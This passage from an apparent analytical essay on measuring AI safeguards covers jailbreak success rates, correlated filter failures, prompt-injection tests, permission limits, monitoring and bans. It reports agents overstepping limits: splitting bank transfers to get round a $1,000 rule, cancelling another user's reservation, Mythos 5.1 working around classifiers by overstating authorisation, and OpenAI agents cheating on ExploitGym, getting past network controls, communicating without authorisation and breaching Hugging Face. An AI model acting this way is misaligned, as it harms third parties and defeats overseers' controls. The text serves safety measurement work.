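The unrealistic test leads to a much larger error. Attack success was 1% on both models when the filter had the plain request, compared with 25% to 48% when it had only what the attacker sent. Anyone who used the 1% to estimate residual harm would underestimate it by a factor of 25 to 48.

Some responses are also hard to classify. A model sometimes refuses and then partly answers, and separate judges marked about 5% of responses as both refusals and harmful. Judges also differ in what they count as harmful. When four language models scored the same stored responses, they agreed on which defence conditions were safer, but the attack success rates from their scores differed by a factor of two to four. A ratio such as b is probably less sensitive to this than the rates themselves, since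 a strict judge lowers the rate both with and without the filter.

Counting blocks works only for safeguards that block. Zhang and colleagues also tested SemanticSmooth, which has the model respond to several paraphrases of a request and then selects one of the responses. It reduced the success of one kind of attack on InternVL3-8B from 57% to 2% without blocking anything. Any refusal in its output comes from the model, so SemanticSmooth would get no credit if we counted blocks, and its contribution shows only in the comparison with the unprotected model. Under the earlier classification, it is a deployment-level safeguard that changes q, the chance that the model answers harmfully, much as a system prompt does.

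### How correlated failures change the total

Alotaibi and Ahmed studied whether several safeguards together prevent as much as their separate results suggest. Suppose two layers see the same harmful requests, and let p₁ and p₂ be the shares that get past each layer when it works alone. The share that gets past both is

$$\text{residual} = p_1 p_2 + \rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2, \qquad \sigma_k = \sqrt{p_k - p_k^2}$$

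where ρ is the correlation between the two layers' failures, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two yes-or-no outcomes. This is the definition of correlation rearranged, and ρσ₁σ₂ is the amount by which the joint failure rate exceeds p₁p₂.

Suppose 20% of harmful requests get past the first layer and 10% get past the second. If the failures are independent, ρ is 0 and only 2% get past both. The standard deviations are 0.4 and 0.3, so if ρ is 0.5, the residual is 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.08, or 8%. An operator who already had the second layer and expected the first to cut the residual from 10% to 2% would only get it down to 8%. The correlation can't go above two thirds in this example, because at that value every request that gets past the second layer also gets past the first. The residual is then 10%, and the first layer adds nothing.

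One of the two layers can be the model's own refusals. In the worked example, the overlap between refusal training and the filter corresponds to a ρ of about 0.27, which doubles the number of remaining harmful answers from 40 to 80.

To use the identity, one needs to know ρ for the requests the service will receive. Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that an obvious way to measure it gives a different quantity. A researcher might attack each safeguard separately, list the harmful tasks that succeeded against each, and compare the lists. But an attacker changes the wording to suit each safeguard, so the lists describe different prompts. They distinguish three quantities:

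- *Behaviour-level co-vulnerability* is the overlap between the harmful tasks that succeed against each safeguard when the attacker can prepare a separate prompt for each.
- *Prompt-level co-failure* is the overlap between failures when every safeguard receives the same prompt. The ρ in the identity is a correlation of this kind.
- *Assembled-stack residual* is the share of tasks that succeed when the attacker works against all the safeguards running together.

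Suppose an attacker can get malware instructions past filter A with one wording and past filter B with another, but each filter would catch the wording that gets past the other. Both filters are vulnerable on the same task but not to the same prompt, so running both would stop both wordings. The attacker might still find another wording that gets past the pair. Safeguards can also behave differently when run together, because some alter the text that later ones receive.

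### Seven safeguards around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed ran their main experiment on Vicuna-7B-v1.5, a small open-weight model from 2023, with 100 harmful tasks and three independent repeats. The seven safeguards were two filters that look for unusual text, an 8-billion-parameter guard classifier, two probes that read the model's activations, a system prompt that encourages refusals, and a method that runs the model on several slightly altered copies of the request and takes a majority vote. Someone who copied only the weights would get none of these safeguards. Without any of them, an automated search for successful prompts got harmful answers on 74% of attempts.

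To interpret the overlap between safeguards, the researchers first measured how much two attacks overlap when there is no safeguard. They ran the same search repeatedly against the unprotected model and compared which tasks succeeded. The correlation between runs averaged 0.620 and ranged from 0.564 to 0.658. Some tasks are easier than others, so two runs tend to succeed on the same ones.

Leaving out the guard classifier, the correlations for pairs of safeguards ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. Five of the 21 possible pairs were above 0.620, but by no more than 0.026, which is far less than the spread between repeated runs. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore could not distinguish any pair of safeguards from two attacks on a model with no safeguards, so the experiment gives no reason to attribute the overlap to the particular safeguards in a pair. The result is still far from showing that the safeguards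 fail independently, since independence would give a correlation near zero.

Task difficulty accounted for 71% of the average correlation by one of their methods and 83% by another. The mixture of blunt and disguised requests in the worked example had the same effect. A correlation of 0.6 between two filters would mostly reflect the model and the list of tasks, rather than a flaw the filters share. The pairs that include the guard classifier had correlations of only 0.014 to 0.110, but this is weak evidence of its independence, because it let through so few attacks that there was hardly any variation to compare.

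The results on shared prompts show why block counts need a comparison with the unprotected model. Alotaibi and Ahmed collected 800 prompts from the attacks and sent each one to every safeguard and to the model alone. For four of the seven safeguards, the user got the model's own response to at least 770 of the 800 prompts. The failures of one text filter and one probe had a correlation of 1, but only because neither blocked any of these prompts.

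They repeated this test on Llama-2-7b-chat, another 2023 model, which refuses much more. The other probe blocked 514 of 800 prompts, but its failures had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the model alone, so nearly every prompt it blocked would have failed anyway. One of the text filters blocked only 295 prompts, but its correlation with the unprotected model was 0.520, so it changed the outcome much more often. Ranking these two safeguards by number of blocks would have put the probe first, even though it changed fewer outcomes.

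The guard classifier was by far the strongest safeguard on Vicuna, reducing attack success from 74% to 3%. Alotaibi and Ahmed then tested it against a language model that read the responses and revised its own prompts. This adversary tried a median of 24 candidates per task instead of 720, but it still got past the guard classifier on 19% of attempts. Alotaibi and Ahmed note that about 81% of its attempts failed, but 78% failed even when the model had no safeguard.

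Measured by b, the guard classifier stopped about 96% of the harmful answers under the original attack and perhaps 13% under the new one. The second figure is rough because the adversary prepared different prompts for the protected and unprotected model, and the small difference between 0.22 and 0.19 could be chance. But the drop in b is very large, even though the model and the classifier stayed the same. An estimate that applied the 96% to a new kind of attacker would credit the classifier for attacks that failed because the model refused or the attacker lacked skill.

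### The complete stack

The guard classifier stopped so many attacks that Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the other six safeguards without it. They first predicted a success rate of 0.47 by counting the tasks that had succeeded against every one of the six separately. When they attacked the six together, 0.57 of attempts succeeded. The best of the six had allowed 0.65 alone, so the other five lowered the success rate by only 0.08, less than half the predicted 0.18.

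The simpler method of multiplying the six separate attack success rates would have done much worse, giving about 0.14. It assumes that the safeguards fail independently, and it counts the model's own effect six times, because each rate describes a safeguard together with the model behind it. The unprotected model already withholds harmful answers on 26% of attempts, so an analyst who wants to multiply should start with the model's attack success rate of 0.74, then multiply by the fraction of harmful answers that each safeguard lets through. Most of these fractions are close to 1 here, so the result is above 0.6, much nearer to the measured figure.

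Separate tests also underestimated how many harmless requests the complete stack would refuse. Vicuna alone refused 8 of 100. When the seven safeguards were tested separately, 60 of the requests were refused by at least one. The complete stack refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the extra refusals to interactions within the stack, since the system prompt and the voting method change what the model receives or produces and so affect the other parts. Assigning those 23 refusals under the removal or Shapley rule would require further tests of different combinations. On another set of 400 harmless requests, the complete stack refused 398, which would make the service unusable in practice.

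A language model labeled which answers were harmful, and an author then checked its labels by hand on a sample of difficult and ordinary responses. Using the author's labels where available changed the baseline correlation from 0.620 to 0.594, and again no pair of safeguards stood out. Like the judges in the study by Zhang and colleagues, the author and the language model often disagreed about individual responses, so small differences between safeguards in this study should carry little weight.

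On Llama-2-7b-chat, attacks on the unprotected model succeeded only about 15% of the time, and the correlation between repeated attacks varied from 0.171 to 0.504, which is too unstable to use as a baseline. The full stack let through none of 300 attacks, but it also refused all 100 harmless requests. The correlation between failures can't be measured without failures, so the method works best on weak safeguards and would need a very large number of attacks to assess strong ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed conclude that their figures apply only to one combination of stack, adversary and target, and that a figure given without all three should not be applied elsewhere.

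### What carries over to current services

Neither study tested a large current model with the filters its developer uses. Zhang and colleagues did their main counts on models with 8 and 12 billion parameters, and the two models that Alotaibi and Ahmed used date from 2023, so the percentages are poor estimates for a commercial service today. But the reasons for measuring the filter's effect separately from the model's don't depend on model size, and some of the same patterns appear in newer experiments.

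One of these patterns is that the same safeguard helps some models more than others. *Alignment Is Local* (2026) tested agents that operate graphical interfaces while a user tries to persuade them to do something harmful. A guardrail reduced attack success from 40.1% to 14.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol (a relative reduction of 64%), from 33.7% to 23.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 (29%), and from 76.7% to 37.2% for Qwen3.7-Plus (51%). Opus 4.8 had the lowest attack success rate without the guardrail, but GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest with it. A buyer who saw only the unprotected results would therefore choose the wrong model for a service with this guardrail, and a buyer who saw only the protected results could not tell which model was safer without it.

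Correlated failures also occur between recent models. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested filters that check an agent's proposed actions before they run. Two Claude models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 test actions that the filters should have blocked. Both missed the same action 5.2% of the time, compared with about 1.1% if their errors had been independent. By the identity above, ρ was about 0.43.

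Combining one of the judges with a set of fixed text rules worked better. The rules alone missed 13.4% of the actions, and the pair missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Yang notes that this doesn't establish independence. The rules also missed about half of the dangerous actions in an area they had not been written for, and nobody in the study was trying to evade them. Still, the comparison suggests that operators gain more from adding a different kind of filter than from adding a second language model with similar judgement.

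Yang also found that a filter can improve without improving the stack. Additional rules for cloud services lowered the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% (under a stricter definition of a miss), but caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. The developer of those rules could truthfully report a 20% reduction in misses, but an operator who already used three judges would see no reduction in harm. The actions in the test were written in advance, so these results compare filters and don't show how often an agent would attempt such actions.

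It is harder to decide how to credit filters that read a model's activations, because their signal comes from the model whose harm they are meant to prevent. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested such filters on 15 open-weight models. Filters that read the activations just before the reply caught 44% of harmful prompts, while the models' own refusals caught 32% with the same number of false alarms.

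That looks like a useful gain, but it followed each model's decision to refuse, and part of it came from refusals that simple text matching had counted as answers. A filter like this has the most difficulty with requests that the model is fully willing to answer, which is when the filter is needed. Mishra and colleagues found that filters that read the activations earlier, at the end of the user's request, depended much less on the model's decision but caught fewer harmful prompts than the models' refusals did. They also cite Karne's result that common filters and monitors flag refused requests 1.1 to 6.4 times as often as answered ones.

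The classifiers that protected Claude Sonnet 4.5 also include a probe on the model's activations. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and that combining the probe with an external classifier stopped more jailbreaks than either alone. This is compatible with Mishra and colleagues' finding, because a probe can add a lot to another filter while repeating much of what the model already does. Cunningham and colleagues also give some reason to expect more from their probe. It keeps reading activations while the model writes its answer, so it can respond to what the model is doing, and their tests counted an attack as a success only when the answer itself was harmful.

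Reading the answer should also help a classifier catch disguised requests. WildGuard judged only the attacker's message. Cunningham and colleagues found that some disguised requests become recognisable once the model starts to answer, since the answer often puts the hidden request back together. So the 41–45% share may not apply to a service whose classifier follows the whole exchange. The 0% share could still apply to any channel that never reaches the classifier, such as images or audio in a service whose filter accepts only text. An operator can find this gap before running any attacks by checking how the software is connected.

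A filter that interrupts answers also makes credit easier to divide, because the service can save what the model had written before the interruption and have it judged later without rerunning the request. The operator then learns how many interruptions prevented something harmful, although a partial answer may not show how harmful the rest would have been. Outside testers usually can't see such records or switch off a commercial service's filters.

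Even a developer with full access can make a comparison that mixes the filter's effect with the model's. Testers working for Anthropic found 13 serious vulnerabilities in about 695,000 attempts against an earlier classifier system, and one in about 198,000 attempts against the newer system with the probe. The rate fell from 0.019 to 0.005 per thousand attempts, but the protected model also changed, from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues did not expect the choice of model to matter much in a similar comparison, because earlier work had found that the robustness of such a system depends mainly on its classifiers. The same may be true here, but confirming it would require testing the same classifiers with both models.

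## Agents whose forbidden actions are blocked by permission limits

When a permission limit rejects an agent's command, a log can show both what the agent tried to do and that it failed. The *attempt rate* is the share of runs in which an agent tries a forbidden action, and the *effect rate* is the share in which such an action takes effect. If both rates come from the same runs, each run has at most one attempt, and only the limit can stop it, then

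$$\text{effect rate} = \text{attempt rate} \times (1 - b)$$

where b is still the chance that the safeguard stops a harmful act. An agent that attempts a forbidden transfer in 40% of runs and completes it in 4% is working under a limit with b at 0.9. As with Services A and B, the completed transfers alone can't distinguish this agent from one that attempts them in 4% of runs with no limit.

### A simulated bank with a $1,000 limit

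Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, tried to measure both rates. The rules of their simulated bank prohibited transfers above $1,000 and splitting a larger payment to get round the limit. They tested each request under three conditions. In the first, the model had no tools and could only reply in text. In the second, it could make transfers, and the software recorded violations but let them through. In the third, it could make transfers, but the software blocked violations. They used two models and five kinds of request, and ran each combination of model, request and condition 50 times, for a total of 1,500 runs.

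| Kind of request | Llama 3.1, text only | Llama 3.1, with tools | Mistral 7B, text only | Mistral 7B, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0% | 63% | 0% | 0% |
| Presented as an internal adjustment | 0% | 85% | 0% | 76% |
| Requires arithmetic first | 0% | 82% | 18% | 57% |
| Claims administrator authority | 0% | 44% | 2% | 26% |
| Claims an emergency | 0% | 12% | 18% | 18% |

The text-only columns count replies that advised breaking the rule, while the columns with tools count violations that the agent attempted or completed. Yu and colleagues conclude that access to tools makes models less safe. Llama 3.1 fits this conclusion well, since it never advised a violation in text. Mistral 7B is a weaker example. Some of its text replies advised violations, although the paper's abstract describes them as perfectly compliant. For emergencies, its rate was 18% with or without tools.

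Yu and colleagues are right that guardrails can hide a model's misalignment, because a perfect limit brings the effect rate to zero whatever the model attempts. For requests that require arithmetic, they give Llama 3.1 an attempt rate of 82% and an effect rate of 41%, and infer that "nearly half of unsafe intentions were suppressed by environmental enforcement". But the 82% comes from the condition in which the software blocked violations, and the 41% from the condition in which it allowed them, so blocking can't be the reason the 41% is lower. In the blocked condition the effect rate should have been zero, since Yu and colleagues assume that the software detects every violation.

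The agent may also have behaved differently in the two conditions. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the agent was asked to transfer $2,000 as an internal correction. It sent two payments of $1,000 when the software allowed violations, but tried to send $2,000 at once when the software blocked them. The prompt was the same and the researchers had chosen settings meant to remove randomness, yet the agent stated these different plans before the software had allowed or blocked anything. Something other than the blocking must therefore have differed between the runs.

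The sample sizes suggest a simpler explanation for the gap. The paper gives 50 runs per condition in one place and 100 for this comparison in another. Rates such as 63% and 85% can't come from 50 runs, because each run would count for two percentage points, so the columns with tools probably combine the blocked and allowed conditions. If the model broke the rule in 41 of 50 blocked runs and 41 of 50 allowed runs, the combined rate would be 82%, and dividing the 41 completed violations by all 100 runs would give 41%. Then the model would have broken the rule equally often in both conditions, and only half of its violations would have taken effect because only half of the runs allowed them. The published figures match this explanation exactly but don't prove it.

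An attempt may also come from confusion about the rule. An agent might reasonably wonder whether a transfer limit applies to an internal correction, or might get the arithmetic wrong. Yu and colleagues think that Mistral 7B's bad text replies mostly came from misreading the rule. Confusion is a less convincing explanation for Llama 3.1's 63% on plain requests. But both models are old and the experiment covers a single task, so its percentages are poor estimates for a current agent.

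### Prompt injection with and without added safeguards

Developers have made cleaner comparisons on newer models by running the same attacks with a safeguard on and off. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in something an agent will read, such as an email that tells it to forward private messages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports a test on coding agents by the security firm Gray Swan. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. The added safeguard was a set of probes that check the content returned by tools for hidden instructions before the model acts on it. These are the results with the models' extended reasoning switched on:

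| Model | Successful attempts, no probes | Successful attempts, with probes | Scenarios breached, no probes | Scenarios breached, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 0.09% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

The probes stopped 78% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded against Fable 5.1, 85% against Opus 5 and 70% against Sonnet 5. These proportions are fairly close, but per 1,000 attempts the probes prevented about 72 successes against Fable 5.1 and only 2 against Sonnet 5. With reasoning off, the success rate against Sonnet 5 rose from 0.15% to 0.20% when the probes were added, but this difference of about four attempts in 8,000 could easily be chance.

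Sonnet 5 without probes did better than either of the other models with them, so the choice of model mattered more than the probes in this test. This doesn't establish a general ranking. Gray Swan trained its attacker on earlier Claude models and used it unchanged, so it may have worked better against some of the newer models than others. In a separate Gray Swan benchmark, which also covers computer use and other tools, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.8% against Opus 5, reversing the order of those two models. The Decoder reported 2.0% for Opus 5 on an earlier version of that benchmark, before Gray Swan added new attacks.

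Even the results without probes include some help from the deployment. If one of Anthropic's cybersecurity or biology classifiers flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5.1. In the separate benchmark, this happened in about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs and 23% of its runs overall. Attacks in that benchmark succeeded about equally often against both models (0.06% and 0.07%), so the rerouting had little effect on the result.

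The credit due to the probes also depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. They reduced successful attempts against Fable 5.1 by 78%, but the number of breached scenarios by only 42%. If every attempt had a 9.26% chance of success in every scenario, 200 attempts at each would almost certainly have breached all 40, yet nine were never breached even without probes. The successes must have been concentrated in the easier scenarios, where a persistent attacker could still succeed after the probes had stopped most attempts. The rate per attempt is the right measure for someone who receives one malicious email, but a company facing a determined attacker should give more weight to the number of breached scenarios.

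Results for older models vary even more. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them, so b was about 0.98. It also reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 controlled a graphical interface, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them, a reduction of only 27%.

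Training can also produce large improvements. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), resistance to hidden instructions rose from 96.23% for the previous model to 99.79% for Astra. This cut successful attacks by a factor of about 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI attributes the improvement to training the model against an automated attacker, so the credit belongs mainly to the weights.

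These tests measure whether the agent follows the hidden instruction, which is close to an attempt rate. Anthropic's coding product also has a classifier that blocks dangerous commands after the agent has chosen them. That classifier would lower the effect rate but not the attempt rate, so its benefit would not appear in a test that counts only attempts. The probes lower both rates because they act before the agent chooses.

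### What a log of blocked attempts leaves out

A limit can log only the forbidden actions it detects. Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, tested an AI assistant on 25 tasks in a working business application. The application's own permission checks stopped most violations, even when the researchers disabled an extra layer of controls. But two changes to the wrong records went through, because the user had permission to make such changes and the commands were valid. A log of blocked commands would contain neither mistake. A bank limit that checks each payment separately would likewise miss two payments of $1,000 that together break the rule.

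Blocking can also change what the agent does next. The assistant completed 23 of the 25 tasks with the additional layer and 17 without it. Sohail and Haider attribute the improvement to error messages that explained what was wrong with a command. Without them, the assistant retried after uninformative errors or reported success when it had failed. The number of blocked commands in a run therefore depends partly on the wording of the software's error messages, which is a reason to count runs with at least one attempt instead of individual commands.

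An agent's behaviour can be the same whether or not a limit exists. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an Australian who asked an agent running on Claude whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The booking software didn't check whether the agent had the right to cancel other people's reservations. The agent tested this by removing the first person on the waiting list, and it couldn't restore the reservation. If the software had made the check, it would have blocked the same command and the attempt would have done no harm.

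Public evidence about blocked actions by the most capable agents comes mostly from developers' monitoring. Anthropic found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it started other agents with permission checks turned off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue aims of its own.

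It is hard to infer the model's disposition to work around permission limits from that percentage, because most outputs probably never involve a limit. If the model encountered a limit in 1 of every 1,000 outputs, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that it worked around 10% of the limits it encountered. According to The Decoder, a May 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, includes 44 incidents in which agents at four companies deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Calculating a rate from that count would also require the number of runs in which agents had the opportunity to act this way.

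### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 incident mentioned earlier, in which OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems, involved both missing or faulty safeguards and models with a strong tendency to break rules. The agents were looking for ways to cheat on ExploitGym, a test of the ability to exploit software flaws. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals and turned off its production classifiers to measure their full capability. OpenAI (2026) first described the test environment as "highly isolated", but the environment relied on a shared internal service with flaws that OpenAI didn't know about.

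OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes four patterns of behaviour to the models: cheating to obtain rewards, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting goals from other agents. It separately lists gaps in the configuration. The agents ran without the production system prompt, the production harness or the model that reviews risky actions, and the monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

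The technical report from OpenAI shows that training contributed too. During one of its training runs, the main internal research model increasingly probed its environment for forbidden routes, and some of this behaviour earned rewards. By the copying test, the resulting tendency belongs to the model, even though mistakes in the training setup partly caused it. Some training tasks were broken or could be solved by cheating.

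The tendency also depended heavily on the task. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on an unauthorised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. An attempt rate from this test would greatly overestimate q, the chance of harmful behaviour, for a service whose users rarely set impossible tasks.

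OpenAI later found that the production harness and system prompt could reduce the tendency to compromise infrastructure on ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. These measures lower q instead of blocking actions. The result comes from preliminary experiments by the company responsible for the incident, and a relative reduction doesn't give the remaining rate. METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research independently investigated the agents' behaviour, but their agreement with OpenAI didn't cover the effectiveness of safeguards (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

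Lorica (2026) argues in *The model may not be your biggest risk* that the disabled filters and weak isolation were architecture and configuration decisions, and that calling the agents "rogue" explains little. He is right that stronger isolation could have prevented the harm. But a gap in a sandbox does no damage unless an agent uses it, and not all agents were willing to. Roughly 700 of the 1,200 agents on the message board joined the attack, while some others explicitly declined. Lu and Bengio attribute the cheating mainly to the model, the failed isolation mainly to the system, and the failure to stop to both.

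In other reported incidents, a configuration error connected Anthropic's test agents to the real internet. An older Claude model continued after recognising that its target was probably real, while a newer one stopped. The two models were in different incidents, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that a model's disposition can affect the harm when isolation fails.

Blocked attempts also preceded the successful ones. On May 8, an agent tried to get internet access and failed, and by May 26 other agents had succeeded. On July 9, network controls blocked an agent's attempt to connect, but the agent then found a way around them. A count of completed harm would have left out both failed attempts. OpenAI acknowledges that it should have responded faster to some early signs.

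### Where a blocked attempt should count

A blocked attempt should count fully in a score of the agent's disposition, but in a harm estimate it should count only by the chance that a similar attempt gets past the limit. Suppose an agent receives 500 requests for transfers above its limit and attempts 82% of them, or 410. If the limit is perfect, none go through. If it blocks 99% of attempts (b = 0.99), about four do, and if it fails completely, all 410 do. Adding the 410 blocked transfers to the harm total would count harm that the limit prevented. Setting the attempt rate q to zero because no money moved would predict no harm even if the limit failed, and would credit the model for harm that the limit prevented.

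The disposition score counts an attempted forbidden action the same whether or not the software allowed it. Testers need to state the prompt and harness, count only runs in which a forbidden action was possible, and look for violations that the limit didn't recognise. They should also record what the agent does after an attempt is blocked. If a limit stops 99% of attempts and an agent tries 50 different ones, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, assuming the attempts are independent. An agent that stops after the first block is much safer behind the same limit, even if both agents attempt forbidden actions in the same share of runs.

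Confused attempts also belong in q, because an agent that misunderstands the limit will still send the money if nothing blocks it. But they are weak evidence that a model knowingly breaks rules. Testers can check whether confusion caused an attempt by stating the rule more clearly and running the task again. The distinction matters even when an action succeeds, as in the Anthropic incidents. The agents' first intrusions into real systems did harm, but they revealed little about whether the agents would knowingly attack a real target, because the instructions described the exercise as a simulation without internet access. Continuing after recognising that the target was probably real is much stronger evidence.

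## Monitoring, account bans and rate limits in an estimate of expected harm

Unlike a permission limit, a monitor usually works after the fact, so it reduces harm only if somebody acts on its flags. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), the company may respond to a suspected violation by warning the user or by throttling, limiting, suspending or terminating the user's access. A warning helps only if the user heeds it. Throttling slows later misuse, and terminating access stops it until the user finds another way in.

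A review that comes too late for any response can measure harm but can't reduce it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a review. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message sent while the filters were off, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which testers attacked the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

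That result probably reflects how the model behaved and who was using it, and neither the filters nor the review can be credited with it. Anthropic acknowledged that a hostile actor could probably have got a job with one of its vendors before April 2026. If one had, the missing filters might have mattered much more.

### Fifty misusers and a ban

Suppose 50 people misuse a service and each gets two harmful answers a day. If the operator bans them all after ten days, they will have received 50 × 2 × 10 = 1,000 harmful answers, compared with 200 if it bans them after two days. The model gives harmful answers at the same rate in both cases, so the whole reduction of 800 is credited to the faster bans.

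Some banned users open new accounts. If half of them return after every ban, each misuser has 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 accounts on average, and the total doubles from 200 to 400. A rate limit that holds each misuser to one harmful answer a day then halves it to 200 again. In general,

$$\text{harmful answers} = \frac{M \times r \times d}{1 - c}$$

where M is the number of misusers, r is the number of harmful answers each gets per day, d is the number of days before a ban, and c is the chance that a banned user returns. The return rate can matter more than the delay. If 90% of banned users come back, the two-day ban eventually allows 2,000 harmful answers without the rate limit, twice as many as a ten-day ban that nobody gets round.

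The formula assumes that the monitor finds every misuser. If it instead finds 40 of the 50 after two days and never finds the other ten, then over 30 days the 40 get 160 harmful answers and the ten get 600, ignoring returning users and the rate limit. Cutting the delay to one day would prevent only 80 of these 760 answers, while finding five more misusers after two days would prevent 280. The average time to detection can look excellent here because it leaves out the ten who are never found, and they cause most of the harm.

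The benefit of the rate limit is also less certain than the calculation suggests. Real limits cap all requests, not just harmful ones, so a misuser can give up harmless requests first. A limit can also slow detection. If the monitor flags an account after four harmful exchanges, a misuser who gets two a day is flagged in two days, and one who gets one a day is flagged in four. Both receive four harmful answers before the ban, so the limit delays the harm without reducing it.

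Even when the rate limit works, the credit it gets depends on which other safeguards are in place. With no bans and no limit, the 50 misusers would get 3,000 harmful answers in 30 days. The limit alone would prevent 1,500 of them, but it prevents only 200 when added to two-day bans with half the users returning. For an operator deciding whether to keep the limit, 200 is the relevant figure as long as the bans continue to work.

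All these figures treat harmful answers as equally bad. If the first answer does most of the damage, a ban two days later prevents little. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in assessing the company's internal use of its models, describes asynchronous monitoring (review after the event) separately from measures that block actions, and assesses reversible and irreversible threats in separate claims. This division is sensible because a late flag is much more useful when somebody can still undo the harm.

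Monitoring can also help against misusers it never finds. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic also used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. A better classifier raises b, the chance that a safeguard stops a harmful act, for every user, and training the model on the new cases lowers q. A count of bans leaves out these effects, and it is hard to interpret because it can rise when misuse increases or when detection improves.

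### From red-team hours to expected harm

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* shows how a developer could combine bans with other safeguards in one estimate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In this one, a hypothetical developer claims that the expected large-scale harm from an AI assistant with its safeguards does not exceed a threshold, which could be a number of deaths or an amount of money per year. The argument covers novices with less than $30,000 who follow one route to harm, and it relies on experts to judge that the assistant adds no comparable risk by other routes.

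Experts first write a representative set of the harmful requests someone on that route would make. A red team with a financial incentive to get past the safeguards then tries to get the requests answered. The developer scores each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected assistant would give. This produces a curve for each tester that relates time spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled.

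Bans would keep interrupting this test, so the developer measures them separately. Testers keep their accounts in the main test but are told when they would have been banned, and the developer adds time to their scores for each ban. Another red team estimates how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the result for illegal methods that the testers can't use. Suppose a tester spends 20 hours getting ten requests answered and would have been banned four times, and a new account takes 15 hours to obtain. The adjusted time is 20 + 4 × 15 = 80 hours. Bans account for 60 of those hours, which would fall to four minutes if anyone could open a new account in a minute.

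The developer combines the adjusted curves and extrapolates them to get E(r), the time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests. A novice who makes Q requests a week would take r/Q weeks without safeguards and r/Q + E(r) weeks with them. The estimate assumes that the novice has the same chance of success after the same requests, however long they took:

$$p_{\text{post}}\!\left(\tfrac{r}{Q} + E(r)\right) = p_{\text{pre}}\!\left(\tfrac{r}{Q}\right)$$

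Here p_pre and p_post are the chances of success with the unprotected and the protected assistant. Expected harm per year is then

$$R_{\text{post}} = a\,D \int_0^\infty p_{\text{post}}(t)\, f(t)\, dt$$

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the average damage from a successful one, and f(t) describes how long novices are willing to keep trying. The last step subtracts R_none, the harm that would occur if nobody deployed the assistant, and compares the difference with T. (The published formula for R_none contains p_pre, apparently a misprint for the chance of success without the assistant, because with p_pre the difference could never be above zero.)

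In this calculation, safeguards reduce harm by making an attempt take longer than most people will persist. Suppose 100 novices try each year. Each needs answers to 100 requests, which takes ten weeks without safeguards. Those who get all the answers succeed 20% of the time, and the others never do. If 40% persist for ten weeks, there are 100 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 8 successful attempts a year. If the safeguards add 20 weeks and only 5% persist for the full 30, there is one successful attempt a year. If there would have been 0.5 successful attempts a year without the assistant, the assistant with safeguards adds 0.5 a year, which the developer multiplies by D.

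The inputs describe different things and rest on very different evidence:

| Input | Mainly describes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success with the unprotected assistant | Model | Capability tests and expert judgement |
| Time to get past refusals and classifiers | Model and deployment | Red-team curves |
| Time lost to each ban | Deployment | Separate ban test |
| Requests made per week | Attackers | Capability tests and expert judgement |
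| Attempts per year, and how long people persist | Attackers | Expert judgement |
| Chance of success without the assistant | Attackers and the outside world | Expert judgement |
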